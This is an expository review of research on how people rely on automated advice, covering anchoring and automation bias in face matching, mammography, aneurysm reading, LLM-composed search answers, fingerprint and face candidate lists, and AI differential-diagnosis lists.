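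People can have a reliance loss of zero and still not follow the machine's advice at the best rate for them. Users of display one would get two more answers right by always following it, since they can hardly tell good advice from bad. The framework gives the best rate for an ideal judge, while signal detection theory gives it for a judge with people's actual sensitivity. Both calculations are useful, but they can give different rates.

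The benchmark is also hard to estimate because nearly every case in most real experiments is unique, so researchers cannot observe how often the machine is right about a particular kind of case. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound by assuming the ideal judge knew the observed outcomes, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases. The framework also does not distinguish a person who misjudges the machine from one who misjudges their own ability.

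The framework changes the interpretation of several well-known experiments. In one by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The machine was so much better that always following it beat participants in every condition. Even the ideal judge gained little from adding their opinions, so no display could have made participants and machine together much better than the machine alone. Gagan Bansal and colleagues used questions from a law-school admission test and a machine about as accurate as the participants. Participants and machine together did better than either alone, but explanations brought no further improvement, and the researchers suspected over-reliance was the reason. Guo and colleagues confirm that participants followed the machine too often, but find that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the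 wrong questions.

In a third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who had to give their own prediction first came closer to the right level of reliance than those who saw the machine's prediction immediately, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. This is a problem for the field because researchers ask for a first answer in order to measure reliance, and asking for it seems to change how much people rely on the machine.

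### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers often add trust questionnaires, which predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's trust scores had a correlation of 0.425 with their tendency to follow the system's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation.

Trust scores and reliance can differ partly because people give one opinion of the whole system on a questionnaire, but decide whether to rely on it case by case. In one experiment, people who checked the evidence tended to trust the system less, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If the evidence supports the advice, a person who distrusts the system still follows it, with good reason.

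People can also come to trust a machine because it agrees with them, which is weak evidence that it is accurate. In the invented example, the machine confirms at least 60 of a person's first answers, and the person would find this just as reassuring if those answers were wrong. Even if questionnaire scores perfectly predicted how often people follow a machine, they would not show whether people follow it in the right cases. Raees and Papangelis therefore argue that researchers should not use trust scores as evidence of appropriate reliance.

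They also found little consistency in which behavioural measures the studies reported. Of the 22 studies, 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, ten RAIR, nine RSR and eight under-reliance. Attempts to improve reliance had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. Differences in the measures may explain some of that disagreement, although the studies also differ in their tasks and participants.

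### Complementarity as a goal

The ambition behind much of this research is complementarity, which means that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. If *L* stands for the average error, the condition is:

*L*(together) < the smaller of *L*(person) and *L*(machine)

Neither of the invented displays meets this standard, since 78 is less than 80. Real teams often don't either. A meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with machines usually beat people alone, but on average did not beat the better of the person or the machine alone. On prediction tasks, the teams did worse on average than the better of the two.

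Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, defend complementarity but concede several weaknesses. They accept that it has little theory behind it, and that nobody can check it at the moment of decision because the calculation needs the right answers. They also accept that it is purely relative, so a poor doctor and a poor classifier can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, and that a good average can hide failures for some groups of patients. Finally, it ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort the gain requires.

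The three philosophers propose treating complementarity as evidence of reliability instead of as the standard of success. They draw on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives right results. A patient can't check a diagnosis made by a doctor using a classifier, but can reasonably accept it if the doctor and classifier are reliable together. One sign of reliability is a record of the two doing better together than either does alone. Others include tests on outside data, sound training and continued monitoring after software updates. The philosophers also want researchers to look for "efficient" complementarity, where the gain in accuracy doesn't depend on exhausting the doctor.

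This demotion is sensible because it addresses what a patient or regulator wants to know, which is whether to accept the result. It also fits cases where complementarity is impossible. No team could outperform a machine that never made mistakes, but a person who deferred to it would still be part of a reliable process. Ferrario and colleagues set this aside as a degenerate case, but the same problem can arise with an imperfect machine.

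### When the system is far more accurate than its user

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft announced a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system uses language models to work through simulated cases, starting with the patient's complaint, then asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. In 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

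The physicians worked without the system, so the study did not measure reliance. But its figures suggest that a doctor would rarely be right to overrule such a system. If the doctor's and system's mistakes in the difficult cases were unrelated, then out of 100 such cases, both would be right in about 30, only the system in 53, only the doctor in 6 and neither in 11. When exactly one of them was right, it would be the system almost nine times out of ten. A doctor who accepted the system's answer in 90% of the cases where only the system was right, and kept their own in half of the cases where only they were right, would get about 81 cases right, compared with 83 if they always deferred. If the same cases tend to be difficult for both, which seems likely, there would be even fewer in which only the doctor was right.

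By the usual definition, a doctor who defers to the system when it is wrong has over-relied, which is a harsh judgment if the doctor had every reason to expect it to be right. Guo and colleagues cite a distinction by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. When the system is this much more accurate than the doctor, the strategy is the better test. Appropriate reliance then means following the system by default and overruling it only for a specific reason that outweighs its record, such as a finding it never received. By this test, an RSR near zero would not by itself show that the doctor had relied on the system inappropriately.

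The default is only as good as the evidence that the system has the same lead in the case at hand. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the comparison did not include specialists and medical teams, who usually handle such difficult cases. The emergency cases came from written records, and Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the software that answered questions about the patient could fill in missing information. Clinicians who reviewed 71 cases from the wider collection corrected 13 of the reference diagnoses. These limits don't cancel a lead of 33 or 47 points, but they matter for reliance because a doctor at the bedside may have the information that the record lacks. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital that will compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions. To measure reliance, researchers would also have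 to show doctors the recommendations and record what the doctors changed.

### Experiments with planted errors

Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the machine, which lets experimenters plant errors. Because they know the right answers and can give every group the same mistakes, they can attribute a difference in behaviour to the display. They also get enough errors to study. If a system is wrong once in 100 cases, a participant would need about 1,000 cases to meet ten errors, and RSR counts only the errors where the participant was right at first.

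But the share of errors can change which display leads to more right answers. Suppose people keep the switching habits of the invented example, and an experimenter plants errors so that the machine alone is right in 20 cases and the person alone in 20. People then give 25 right answers with display two and 22 with display one. If in real use the machine alone is right in 40 cases and the person alone in ten, they give 32 right answers with display one and 29 with display two. People's habits would probably change as well. Someone who meets an error every few minutes has a reason to keep checking, but a doctor who hasn't seen one for weeks may not.

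Planted errors can also differ from the errors a real system makes. A real classifier tends to fail on blurred photos or unusual specimens, where people often fail too. An error planted at random in an easy case is much easier to catch, so it may make a display look safer than it is.

The participants also differ from real users. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people, mostly crowd workers recruited online, and about 45% set tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. Most measured single encounters, although reliance may change as people get to know a system. A crowd worker who accepts a wrong bird name loses at most a small bonus and usually can't go and look at the bird. Such experiments can show that one display makes people more likely than another to follow bad advice under the same conditions, but not how often a radiologist or a mushroom picker will follow it.

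## A single answer and its effect on judgement

Suppose the app shows the walker only "Species A". The name may act as an anchor, the psychologists' term for a first answer or figure that pulls later estimates towards it. It may also replace the open question "what is this mushroom?" with the narrower "is this A?". The walker then looks up A and finds that the brown cap fits. If B's cap is also brown, the check leaves the odds of A to B at 48 to 27, the ratio of the classifier's scores, and the walker still doesn't know that B was a candidate. Or the walker may stop at the name and never look at the gills.

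Anchoring, early stopping and narrowing of the question can all lead to the same wrong answer, and an experiment that records only final answers can't distinguish between them. Anchoring is the easiest to measure. Researchers can detect early stopping from signs such as shorter reading times or fewer searches. Narrowing of the question has the least direct evidence, because a final answer doesn't show which alternatives a person considered.

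### Same person or different people

Face matching suits the study of anchoring because both faces are in view and there is little else to search for. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of unfamiliar faces. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain they were different people to absolutely certain they were the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a verdict, "same person" on green or "different people" on orange, and read that it came from a computer or from a human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw "same person" and half saw "different people", so half of all verdicts were wrong.

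| Verdict shown | Matching pairs judged "same" | Non-matching pairs judged "same" | Sensitivity *d*′ | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The signal in this task is a matching pair, so a higher criterion (*c*) means more reluctance to declare a match. The verdict changed the criterion but had no clear effect on sensitivity. Responses shifted by 0.39 of a step on average, and by a full step near the middle of the scale, enough to turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain".

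Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann suggested after an earlier experiment that such labels draw attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues disagree, because distraction should have made people worse at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. Their results favour anchoring as the explanation, but do not rule out a small loss of sensitivity among people who read "same person".

The figures in the table imply that volunteers were right about 77.5% of the time with a correct verdict, 70.5% with a wrong one and 75.5% with none. Wrong verdicts therefore lowered accuracy by about five points, and correct ones raised it by two. Overall accuracy stayed between 73% and 75%, so it doesn't reveal the harm from wrong verdicts. Officers at border gates are there to catch the algorithm's mistakes, which are the cases in which its verdict makes them less accurate.

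Volunteers' answers shifted equally whether the verdicts were said to come from a person or a computer. This was despite more volunteers saying they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than a computer's (8%).

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

The effect was much larger in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 mean normal or benign and 4 and 5 mean suspicious enough to consider a biopsy. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

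| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced readers also moved further towards it than the other two groups did, with a mean bias score of 4.0 compared with 2.4 and 1.2.

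If the middle column describes the 28 images with correct suggestions, the inexperienced readers rated about 62% of the 40 images correctly, and the very experienced readers about 71%. Readers who copied every suggestion would have got 70%. So the inexperienced readers followed many wrong suggestions and also departed from some correct ones, like the users of display one in the invented example.

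These results are consistent with anchoring but do not show how it worked. Every reading came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 images unaided, and some of those images may have been difficult anyway. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the radiologists' association that publishes the journal, the interface also offered a heatmap, so the category was not the only cue. Average reading time fell during the experiment, perhaps because readers searched less, but practice alone would also make them faster.

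A separate mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, produced a similar pattern. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and wrong 72% of the time when it was incorrect. The radiologists' experience made no significant difference in that study.

### False alarms and missed findings

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from commercial software and once without. The software raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans. When the radiologists used it, they had to look at its marks before the original images.

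Three of the readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience. Without the software, they rated the falsely marked places "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 readings, but with it they did so in seven. Board-certified radiologists went from 18 to 14, a change that could easily be due to chance, and specialist neuroradiologists stayed at 19.

Many residents who no longer answered "certainly not" still did not diagnose an aneurysm, but their loss of certainty affected their advice. They recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false alarms, compared with nine when they read the same places unaided. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

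The study measured anchoring, since the same person judged the same artery with and without the software's mark. Average reading time also fell from 179 to 136 seconds, which may mean readers searched less. However, the researchers chose scans with correct marks and false alarms, so they did not test what readers miss when they rely on software that has missed something.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the system had failed to flag, their median detection rate dropped from 71% unaided to 39% with the system. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers fixated less, and more briefly, when they reviewed these cases. They had in effect taken the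 absence of a mark to mean that there was nothing to find. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, but it comes closest to observing readers end a search too soon.

### Who resists a wrong answer

Experience seems to help, though how much varies widely between studies. In Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues' *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), 20 radiology residents judged 15 invented breast cases. For each case, they read a written description, with no images, and a line giving the AI's estimated risk of malignancy. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it.

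Residents in their first three years chose the right management, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sensible and 45.3% when it was wrong. For malignant cases, the figure fell from 92% (23 of 25 answers) to 48% (12 of 25). Accuracy hardly changed among residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. They chose correctly in 90.7% of cases with a sensible estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one.

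In 19.4% of the cases that residents classified correctly, they still chose the management that the wrong estimate implied. An experiment that recorded only the diagnosis would have missed this effect.

Oddly, fourth-year residents resisted wrong estimates, while the accuracy of radiologists with more than 15 years' experience fell to 45.5% in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. BI-RADS categories divide a continuous range of suspicion, so even an expert may have no firm reason to reject a neighbouring category on a borderline image. An aneurysm reader can follow the artery or view it from another angle, and the written cases stated the findings. This would fit Ihde's account, which suggests that knowledge helps most when people can check the object itself. But the groups were tiny, with three specialists in one study and five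 in the other.

Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared trained tutors with lay people on decisions about teaching. When the AI gave only a label and that label was wrong, 66% of tutors' answers and 75.5% of lay people's answers were wrong too. Some of these people would have been wrong anyway, but a group without AI suggestions made significantly fewer such errors.

### More confidence, same diagnosis

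A suggestion can change how sure a doctor is of a diagnosis without changing the diagnosis itself. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents in Romania assess mammograms of 223 breasts, for a total of 2,230 readings. Four weeks later, the residents saw the images again, along with their own first answers and the output of a commercial system, which marked suspicious areas and gave a level of suspicion.

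| Change at the second reading | Share of readings |
|---|---|
| BI-RADS category changed | 9.7% |
| Confidence changed, category did not | 14.6% |
| Either changed | 24.3% |

When the residents changed the category, in 36.6% of cases they said the system had pointed out something they had overlooked, and in 32.4% they said they trusted it over their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, they cited trust in the system in 83.4% of cases and an overlooked finding in 5.5%, so most of these changes came without any new evidence from the image.

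The share of readings made with high confidence (4 or 5 out of 5) rose from 70.0% to 81.3%. Exact agreement with an expert panel went from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Residents who become more confident but not more accurate may be less willing to consult a senior colleague, though the study did not test this.

Agreement between a resident and the system is some evidence that both are right, so a modest rise in confidence can be reasonable. Residents also did better on the most important cases when they used the system. They rated as suspicious 82.3% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious, up from 72.0%, without more false alarms. But no group read the images a second time without the system, so the second look may account for part of every change.

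### How often the machine was wrong

The size of these effects depends heavily on how the researchers chose the errors.

| Study | Source of the answers | How often they were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | Invented verdicts | Half of the verdicts |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated system | 12 of 40 after a correct run of ten |
| Kim and colleagues | Commercial software | False alarms on 10 of 20 selected scans |
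| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Estimates written for the study | Half of the estimates |
| Cîrlig and colleagues | Commercial software | As the errors occurred, none planted |

Sánchez argues that the mammography figures can't be applied to clinical practice, because the system was simulated, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. If inexperienced readers kept the same habits with a system that was wrong in 5% of cases, they would rate about 77% of images correctly instead of 62%, but rarer errors might make them check less.

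A high error rate can be realistic. About 2% of people have a cerebral aneurysm. If software detects 95% of aneurysms and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy scans, then among 1,000 people it would flag 19 of the 20 with an aneurysm and 98 of the 980 without one. Most scans would be unmarked, but about five out of six flagged scans that a resident saw would be false alarms.

### One composed answer or a list of links

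Search engines used to show a ranked list of pages. Many now put an answer written by a language model above the list or in its place, a shift that *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes as one from "navigation" to "synthesis".

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 90 online workers. One group used a conventional search engine, and the other used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose without links. Each participant made five choices, each time picking which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The researchers selected the last pair because the model tended to mix up one car's cargo space with the seats up and its cargo space with the seats down.

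| | Links | Composed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the last choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

On the last choice, 30 of the 51 people whose tool composed an answer asked only one question. The model gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car. The other seven got a correct answer and chose the right car. All 11 people who asked four or more questions got correct answers and chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked about either car again, which is direct evidence that people stopped searching. They also did not realize anything was wrong, and rated the tool as reliable as the other group rated the search engine.

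However, the experiment varied accuracy as well as presentation. The links led to pages with the right measurements, while the composed answer contained a wrong one, so some of the gap comes from the content rather than the form. The researchers ran the experiment in spring 2023, and a current model would be much less likely to make that mistake.

### Colouring the doubtful figures

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues kept the composed answer and varied only its colours. They recruited 120 people to make three choices, the last of which again involved a likely error. The colours were based on the probability that the model had assigned to each measurement as it wrote the answer. One group saw measurements with a probability above 50% in green and the rest in red, a second group saw only the red, and a third saw plain text.

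On the last choice, 26% of people who saw plain text were right, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw red alone. The colours worked by getting people to search again. Among people whose first question had asked for the full comparison, only two of the 19 with plain text asked a useful follow-up question on either of the last two choices. With colours, five of 24 asked one when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 when it was likely to be wrong.

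The conditions favoured the participants. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements in advance for everything except the first question of the last choice, so the likely error tended to appear in red, and a second question would usually produce the right figure. Even with this help, more than four in ten people chose the wrong car. The test shows how people respond when a warning marks the right place, but a model that gave a wrong figure with high confidence would show it in green.

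### Later comparisons

Several later studies come closer to separating the form of an answer from its content. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against a document. Some had the full text, some had a ranked list of relevant passages, and some had a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages were about as accurate as people with the full text, and they worked faster. People with the model's explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate, especially when the answer was long.

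*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments on learning, with 10,462 participants. The results support the theory that people who read a model's summary risk shallower knowledge than people who work through links, even when the core facts are the same. The proposed reason is that a summary spares readers the work of finding and combining sources. Summaries can also shift opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock results pages on disputed public issues, and those whose page included an AI summary reported views closer to the summary's stance than those who saw no summary.

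People can protect themselves from wrong answers by consulting the source. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos more accurately with an AI assistant. The experimenters then replaced it, without telling participants, with an assistant that gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell to around 20% on questions where participants had not watched the relevant part of the video.

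Links beneath a composed answer seem to lead few people to the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 Americans and found that they clicked a source cited in Google's AI Overview in only about 1% of visits. They also clicked less and abandoned their browsing sessions more often on pages with an Overview, although Google may show Overviews mainly for questions that need little reading.

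Teaching people to check information as they search is difficult. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave 261 people a medical question, such as whether traction helps low back pain. Some saw ten links, some saw links below a deliberately wrong AI overview, and some also had a chatbot that coached them in evaluating sources. The chatbot did not significantly improve their answers or lead them to search more, and using it took time away from the search results.

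### The case for a single answer

Speed is the most consistent benefit. The composed answer halved the time per choice without loss of accuracy on the four choices where it was reliable, and people much preferred it. Speed matters to a radiologist with a long list of scans, and even more to an officer who has seconds to check each traveller.

A correct answer can also help the least skilled users most. In the aneurysm study, residents found 69% of the aneurysms unaided and all of them with the software. Software also helped in large trials, where its errors occurred at their natural rate. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and cut the reading workload by 44%. The number of cancers that surfaced between screenings did not rise. In a colonoscopy trial, software that pointed out possible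 growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%.

These trials support single answers that are easy to check, since the software pointed to a place and the doctor only had to look there. Sánchez suggests that this is why such systems help, whereas a finished diagnosis takes almost as much work to check as to reach. This explanation is plausible but untested. Relying on the doctor's check also has a drawback when the system is much better than the doctor. In a trial that Sánchez describes, most physicians who could consult GPT-4 would have done better to adopt its answer. Physicians with access scored 76% on written cases, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

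Some tasks require a single answer. A gate has to open or stay shut, and someone who asks which of two cars to buy gains nothing from a ranked list of the two. Designers still have to decide what the single answer should be about. If a walker wants to identify a wild food and the second most likely species is poisonous, the best single answer is "do not eat this" rather than the name of the most likely species.

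## How order, length and scores shape the reading of a candidate list

Police who search a face database usually get a list of candidates instead of a single answer. The search starts with a probe image, such as a still from a shop's security camera. Software turns the face into a row of numbers and compares it with the rows for stored photos, which may be mugshots, driving licences or passport pictures. Each stored photo gets a similarity score, and the interface lists the highest-scoring photos in order, often with their scores and sometimes with personal details. A human reviewer then decides which candidate, if any, is the person in the probe. Fingerprint searches follow the same steps, starting from a mark found at a crime scene.

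A candidate list can influence the reviewer through the order of the candidates, their number and the score shown beside each one. These influences are hard to separate in everyday use because the top candidate also has the highest score and usually looks most like the probe, so researchers have to reorder the candidates or change the scores.

### The same fingerprint in different places

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested how the position of the true match in a candidate list affected 23 working fingerprint examiners. AFIS stands for automated fingerprint identification system. A journal article with two more authors followed in 2012. For each of 160 marks of medium or low quality, the researchers had software list 10 or 20 candidates from a database of just over 3,000 sets of prints. They then inserted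 the true match at the top of the list, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom, or left it out.

Different examiners received the same mark with the match at different positions in the candidate list, so the researchers could compare responses to an identical pair of prints. The examiners thought they were doing ordinary casework. They had to judge every candidate on the list, even after finding a match, and made 55,200 comparisons in all.

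| Place of the true match | How often examiners failed to identify it |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Second or third | 28.3% |
| Eighth or fifteenth | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

Chance could easily explain these differences, but examiners did spend longest on a match when it came first. When they worked quickly, they were also more likely to miss a match lower down the list than one at the top. This gap was smaller in comparisons that took longer.

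Dror and Wertheim suggest that examiners may expect less of lower candidates and so give them less attention. That is plausible, but they concede that short viewing times are only correlated with errors. Examiners may also have spent some of the extra time on the first candidate getting to know the crime-scene mark. However, in a later experiment with new prints, in which the researchers varied order and scores together, the position of the match had no significant effect on misses or viewing time.

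False identifications matter more, because they can implicate an innocent person. Examiners made 49 in the first experiment, or 0.09% of comparisons. Dror and Wertheim thought 37 of these might be clerical errors, because the examiner had marked more than one match on the same list. Whether or not those 37 are counted, the false identifications clustered in the first two places on the list. In some cases the true match was further down the same list, which the researchers take as proof that position caused the error.

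That doesn't follow, because apart from the inserted match, the candidates seem to have stayed in the software's order, so those at the top were also the best lookalikes. An examiner who overlooked the true match might have picked the same lookalike wherever it appeared on the list. The second experiment offers better evidence, because the researchers shuffled some of its lists so that position no longer reflected similarity. The 31 false identifications still clustered near the top, and in the ten-candidate lists they were more common after shuffling. A bias towards the top therefore seems likely, though the evidence comes from very few errors.

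### Longer lists and larger databases

A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but it also gives the reviewer more chances to pick a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer has a 1% chance of mistaking any one stranger for the person in the probe. If the mistakes are independent, the reviewer will make at least one about 10% of the time with a list of ten strangers, and 63% of the time with a list of 100.

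Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that lists of 100 faces led to more false alarms and fewer correct identifications than shorter lists. Reviewers were also slower and less confident, and experience did not prevent these effects. Response times suggested that reviewers reached correct answers quickly and guessed when their search failed. A long list may therefore do harm partly by keeping people at the task after they have stopped searching effectively.

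Moderate differences in list length may not matter much. The fingerprint examiners missed matches about equally often in lists of 10 and 20, although they spent less time on a match when the list was longer. But they had to judge each print separately, so the result may not apply to someone scanning a page of faces, who can skip some altogether.

A very long list has limited benefit when the software is good. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) cites a US government test in which leading algorithms searched 1.6 million mugshots. The right person was in the top ten in 80% to 97% of searches, depending on the algorithm. A longer list could therefore have added the right person in at most 20% of searches with the weakest of these algorithms and 3% with the best.

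White and colleagues tested how reviewers use a short list. Software searched more than a million Australian passport photos and returned the eight faces closest to each applicant. The researchers put the faces in random order and included an older photo of the applicant in half the lists. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or say the applicant was absent.

| Participants | Correct answers |
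|---|---|
| Untrained people (48) | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists (24) | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners (7) | 69.1% |

Someone who always answered "absent" would have scored 50%, more than the first two groups, but would have found no applicants. Years of service did not predict accuracy among the passport staff, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. The specialists did better mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces, but they missed applicants who were in the list about as often as everyone else.

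In an older experiment with line-ups of ten faces, people made errors only about 30% of the time. Part of the difference is that the passport photos were often taken years apart, while the older experiment used photos from the same day. But ageing can't explain why people also did badly on lists that did not contain the applicant. White and colleagues attribute this to the software being good at finding lookalikes. The eight best matches among a million strangers look far more like the applicant than the eight best among a thousand, so the size of the database matters as well as the length of the list.

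The same thing can happen with fingerprints. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Dror and Wertheim point out that the two prints were remarkably similar and that the examiners saw Mayfield's only because a computer could search tens of millions of prints. They argue that examiners should require more similarity to declare a match from such a search than to declare one with a suspect whom police found by other means. When they wrote, they knew of no professional guidance on how to adjust.

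### The number beside each face

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested the effect of scores on 149 Americans recruited online. They showed each participant a photo of an armed robber and three candidates with "biometric confidence scores". The candidates were lookalikes whom the researchers presumed innocent, so anyone who chose one made a mistake. The faces appeared in random order, but the first candidate always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84.

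| Score and place | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of mistaken choices |
|---|---|---|
| 98, first | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90, second | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84, third | 3.20 | 33.6% |

People rated faces with lower scores as less similar, but the 110 who mistakenly chose a candidate divided almost evenly among the three. Another 37 correctly chose nobody. Stewart and Kukucka conclude that automation bias impeded the search, but their data show no effect of the scores on whom people chose.

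Even the change in ratings may not be due to the scores. The highest score always came first, so participants may have favoured the first face whatever its score. Showing the 98 in each of the three positions equally often could have separated the effect of score from the effect of position.

The attention check makes the result even harder to interpret. Participants had to pick out the true statements from a list of six about the candidates, such as that one had served in the US Coast Guard. Only 21 of the 149 (14%) passed by making fewer than two errors, barely more than the 11% expected if everyone had tossed a coin for each statement. The researchers had planned to exclude those who failed, but kept them because so few had passed.

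Stewart and Kukucka argue that inattention usually weakens effects, so the true influence of scores may be larger than they measured. They may be right, since people can't be influenced by scores they haven't read. But inattention also makes the other explanation for the ratings more plausible, because a person can favour the first face without reading the scores. The study can't show how a reviewer who studied the scores would have behaved.

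In a second task, the same participants saw personal details instead of scores, and these did affect their choices. Of the 84 people who chose someone, 51.2% picked the candidate with convictions for similar crimes, 26.2% the one who had been in prison when the crime took place, and 22.6% the one who had served in the Coast Guard. A story may be more persuasive than a number. But all the faces in this task were Black and all those in the other were White, while most participants were White, so race may also explain the difference between the tasks.

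Scores also affected the fingerprint examiners unevenly. Dror and Wertheim widened the range of scores on some lists and found no overall effect on misses. In their third experiment, however, examiners spent longer on prints with higher scores. In both studies, the scores, or something that went with them, were more clearly related to how people examined or perceived the candidates than to what they decided.

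People can easily misread these scores. At most one of the three Towson candidates could have been the robber, yet the scores add up to 272, so they can't be percentage chances of guilt. A face-matching score usually measures how alike two photos are, whereas softmax scores divide a total of one among the labels. The same face-matching score can imply different things depending on how many people the software searched. If one stranger in a million would score 98 or more against a given probe, a search of 10,000 people would turn up such a stranger about once in 100 searches, while a search of ten million would turn up about ten.

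### Lists of possible diagnoses

A differential diagnosis is a doctor's list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and software can now suggest one from what the patient reports. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues tested such a list in a randomised trial with 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital (*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, 2021). Each physician read 16 case histories and had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses. Half of the physicians also saw ten diagnoses suggested by AI. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's list contained the right diagnosis in exactly half of them.

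| Cases | Physicians right with the list | Physicians right without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Right diagnosis not on the list | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| All cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |

The list appears to have helped physicians when it contained the right diagnosis and done harm when it didn't, but the trial was small and chance could explain each difference. The cases where the list lacked the right diagnosis were also harder for physicians who never saw it. Comparing the two kinds of case would therefore greatly exaggerate the list's influence. The fair comparison is across each row, between physicians who saw the list and those who didn't.

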